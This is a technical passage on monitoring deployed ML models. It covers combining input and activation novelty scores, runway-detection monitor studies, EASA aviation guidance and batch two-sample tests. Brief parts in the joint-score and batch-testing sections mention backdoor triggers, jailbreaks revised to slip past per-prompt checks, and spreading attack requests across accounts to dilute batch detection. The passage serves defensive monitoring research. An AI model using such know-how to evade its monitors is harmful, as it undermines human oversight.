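The "either" rule detects more partly because it flags more cases. A fair comparison keeps the total false positive rate at 1%. If the triggers are independent, this means setting each one's rate to about 0.5% under the "either" rule, or 10% under the "both" rule. The pair is worth using only if it then catches more than the better trigger does alone at 1%.

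### Cases where only one signal is high

When exactly one trigger fires, the "either" rule escalates the case and the "both" rule does not. The "both" rule therefore misses the cases that are the main reason to have two signals, such as a new kind of input that feature collapse has made look familiar inside the model, or an ordinary-looking prompt that sets off a backdoor. But it also avoids many false alarms, such as those caused by a harmless change in brightness that doesn't affect the activations. Probe cascades in which a second stage must confirm the first stage's alarm are also "both" rules.

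A joint score treats these cases less uniformly. One way to build it is to replace each score with the share of ordinary cases that score at least as high, p₁ for the input and p₂ for the activations, and add their logarithms:

s = −ln p₁ − ln p₂.

If the two scores are independent on ordinary cases, escalating whenever p₁p₂ is below about 0.0013 gives a 1% FPR. A case in the top 3% on both scores has a product of 0.0009, so this joint rule escalates it even though neither trigger would fire alone. A case in the top 0.8% on one score and exactly average on the other has a product of 0.004, so the joint rule does not escalate it, although the "either" rule would. When one score is average, the other has to be in about the top 0.26% for the joint rule to escalate the case.

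The threshold of 0.0013 is wrong if the scores overlap. With full overlap, p₁ equals p₂, and the rule flags 3.6% of ordinary cases instead of 1%. The operator should therefore compute the joint score on real reference cases and use those scores to set the threshold.

### Hybrids of activations and outputs

Most of the published evidence on joint scores comes from combining activations with the model's outputs. For example, Ren and colleagues added output perplexity to activation distance, and the sum ranked summaries better than either did alone. Li and colleagues tested two such hybrids on image classifiers. The first, their own baseline Hybrid-Add, puts Mahalanobis distance and maximum softmax probability on a common scale and adds them. The second, virtual-logit matching (ViM), is an established method that combines activations with the raw class scores, or logits.

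Both hybrids improved detection of texture photographs for many models. On the wildlife and plant photographs and on ImageNet-OOD, Hybrid-Add had no clear advantage over its two components. ViM didn't consistently beat them either, and for Vision Transformers on ImageNet-OOD it was little better than plain Mahalanobis distance and sometimes worse.

A classifier computes its logits from the last layer's activations, typically as z = Wh + b. If a new image produces the same h as a familiar one, it also produces the same logits and confidence, so combining activations with confidence cannot separate the images. Adding output confidence could therefore help very little for the small classifier whose activations for dogs almost coincided with those for cats. A hybrid can help only when h differs and one of the two scores doesn't reflect the difference.

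The output half also causes false alarms on ambiguous photographs. Li and colleagues tested how well logit-based scores separate ImageNet-OOD images from ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several objects, and found an AUROC of only about 0.6.

An input score does not depend on h, so it can differ between two images that the model maps to the same activations. The hybrids that Li and colleagues tested include no input score, so pairing one with an activation score could distinguish images that those hybrids can't.

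### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, did combine input and activation monitors. Their model finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. They sort monitors into three types:

- **Operational design domain (ODD) monitors** check whether the system is working under the conditions its designers specified.
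- **OOD monitors** compare the input data with the training distribution.
- **Out-of-model-scope monitors** use the model's activations or outputs to look for signs of an error.

They put all activation monitors in the last group because an unusual activation may come from a new input or from the model processing a familiar one incorrectly, and the monitor can't distinguish between the two. Like Guérin and colleagues, they judge these monitors by the errors the monitors catch.

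The researchers trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the test images. An error was a missed runway, a false detection or a box that didn't fit the runway closely enough.

The ODD monitor checked that the aircraft's recorded position and orientation were within set limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of no more than 10 degrees. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flagged the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor was a box monitor like Outside-the-Box, fitted to the activations that correct detections produced in the last layer before the output.

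The table converts the published results into shares of the model's errors and of its correct results. A combination of monitors rejects an image if any one of them fires.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Activations | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Conditions and image properties | 37% | 34% | 21% |
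| Conditions and activations | 37% | 25% | 27% |
| Image properties and activations | 35% | 25% | 26% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because a combination catches nearly as many errors as the total its monitors catch separately. But monitors that rejected images at random would show the same pattern. The model would be wrong on about 20% of the images they rejected, since that is its overall error rate, and the percentage for the image-property monitor is barely higher.

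When the image-property monitor was added, it rejected more of the images that the activation monitor had accepted, and the model was wrong on about 19% of these. The model was wrong on 18% of all the images the activation monitor had accepted, so rejecting the same number of extra images at random would have worked about as well on this test set. The study doesn't test whether the activation monitor alone, with a looser setting, would have done better than the two together at the same rejection rate.

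According to the published figures, a "both" rule that escalated only when the image-property and activation monitors fired together would have caught about 5% of the errors and flagged 2% of the correct results. Roughly 40% of its alarms would have been on errors, only slightly more than for the activation monitor alone.

### Corrupted runway images

The image-property monitor was more useful when the researchers degraded the test images with noise, blur, fog or added brightness. With the mildest noise, the model made errors on 32% of images. The activation monitor caught 12% of these errors. The image-property monitor caught all of them, but it also rejected more than 99% of the correct results, so it was detecting the noise rather than the errors.

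In the thickest fog, the two monitors together rejected 96% of images, although the model was right on 71%. An operator may still want these rejections, because the system's specified operating conditions exclude fog. The ODD monitor couldn't enforce that rule, since the dataset contained no weather records.

Neither monitor worked well on a medium level of "frosted" blur. Each caught about 16% of the errors. Together they caught 29% but also rejected 35% of the correct results. Dario and colleagues recommend running the input monitors first and leaving finer decisions to the activation monitor. They also conclude that monitored systems are still unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

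### Checking for the features a model relies on

The monitor in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the activations contain the features the model needs for its task, rather than whether they are unusual.

Their model is a Vision Transformer that locates the four corners of a runway. It divides each image into 256 patches and computes a vector of 384 values for each. The researchers decomposed these vectors into 512 features, with at most eight active in any patch. The images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. Features that were active about equally often in all four sources, such as runway edges, counted as "content". The half that varied most between sources, such as colour or texture, counted as "style". By the researchers' measure, 82% of the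 model's reliance was on content features.

The monitor is a logistic regression on which features are active in a summary of the image:

p = σ( b + Σ βⱼaⱼ ), with b ≤ 0 and βⱼ ≥ 0,

where aⱼ is 1 if feature j is active and 0 otherwise. Each feature it finds can raise p but never lower it, and a low p means that the system should discard the prediction. Suppose b is −4, and a runway edge and a threshold marking have weights of 2 and 3. If both are present, p is σ(1), or 0.73. If neither is, p is σ(−4), or 0.02. A reviewer can see which features were missing, which a single distance would not show.

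Training selected about 34 of the 512 features, 78% of them content features, and the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96. But the negative examples were crops with all four runway corners outside the picture, so the test shows that the monitor can tell whether the runway is in view. That is much easier than predicting errors on images that do show the runway. The model's median error was 1.9 pixels and its mean error was 4.4, which suggests that a minority of images had large errors. The experiment didn't test whether the monitor flags those images.

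The monitor is a probe, not a novelty score, because it trains on labelled examples of both kinds. Valentin and colleagues say it complements input monitors and Mahalanobis distance, but they don't measure what it adds to either. Reliance on content features may also be a weak sign of quality, since a version of the model trained from scratch had a similar score of 80% but a mean error of 7.4 pixels.

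### What European aviation guidance asks for

Valentin and colleagues present their monitor as a way to meet guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They read this guidance as naming three things to monitor: the input, the output and the model's "situation representation", which they equate with its activations.

EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), supports the first two more clearly than the third. It asks for systems that can monitor whether their inputs stay within the specified operating domain, in both range and distribution. They should also monitor whether their outputs stay within performance limits and whether confidence in those outputs is at the specified level. The system should record the results, and user training should cover what to do when a monitor reports a problem.

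"Situation representation" appears in a separate chapter on teamwork between people and AI, where it means the machine equivalent of situation awareness. The machine processes information about the environment, the system and the user to anticipate what comes next. A system might satisfy this by tracking the aircraft's state, without anyone examining a network's activations. An activation score could still help provide the required indication of confidence, which EASA wants to be based on measurements or quantified uncertainty.

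The concept paper is not binding, but EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. It opened them for comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

### Testing a whole batch

Inputs can stay within range while their distribution changes. If every image in a week is taken from 2.5 to 3 nautical miles away, each one passes the range check, but the week as a whole is unusual. A two-sample test can detect this by comparing a batch of recent cases with a reference sample and estimating how likely such a difference would be if both came from the same distribution.

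Averaging scores over a batch can reveal changes too small to detect in a single request. Suppose a change in traffic raises every request's novelty score by 0.1 standard deviations. For single requests, the AUROC is about 0.53, barely better than guessing. But the average of 10,000 independent scores has a standard error of 0.01 standard deviations, so the batch average is ten standard errors above its usual value.

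Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of running such tests on images. One was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

Z = max |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|,

where F_p(z) and F_q(z) are the shares of reference and recent values that are at most z. If 40% of reference cases but only 25% of recent ones have a confidence below 0.9, Z is at least 0.15. For data with K values per case, the researchers tested each value separately and raised an alarm if any test was significant at α/K, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below α. They also tried maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the values jointly through the similarities between cases.

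Across the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues simulated, tests on the output probabilities of an already trained classifier outperformed the other methods, including tests on raw pixels. The number of tests may be part of the reason. Splitting a 5% significance level across ten class probabilities leaves 0.5% for each test, but splitting it across the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image leaves 0.0016%. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that a shift in the inputs can disappear completely in a compressed representation, which is feature collapse at the level of a batch. An operator can guard against this by testing both input scores and activations, each at half the permitted false-alarm rate.

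*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at ICML in 2026, applies a batch test to language-model activations. It was motivated by evidence that attackers who keep revising their prompts can evade even the strongest checks on single prompts. The test needs only attack-free traffic as a reference. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies the directions in the activations that separate the batch from normal traffic, which a reviewer can use as a starting point.

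Ordinary traffic dilutes the attacks, which is a major difficulty. If 50 of 10,000 requests are attacks and each scores one standard deviation too high, the average score rises by only half a standard error. If the same 50 come from one account that sent 100 requests, that account's average is five standard errors too high. How the operator groups requests can therefore matter as much as the choice of test, although an attacker can respond by spreading requests over many accounts.

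Large batches also make harmless changes easy to detect. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) addresses this with a test that reduces each case to an outlier score and raises an alarm only if the new batch is substantively worse than the reference sample, not merely different.

Even a correct batch alarm doesn't identify which cases to escalate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to distinguish recent cases from reference ones, then having someone label the cases it most confidently classifies as recent. If the deployed model gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. If it gets them right, the operator can add them to the reference data.
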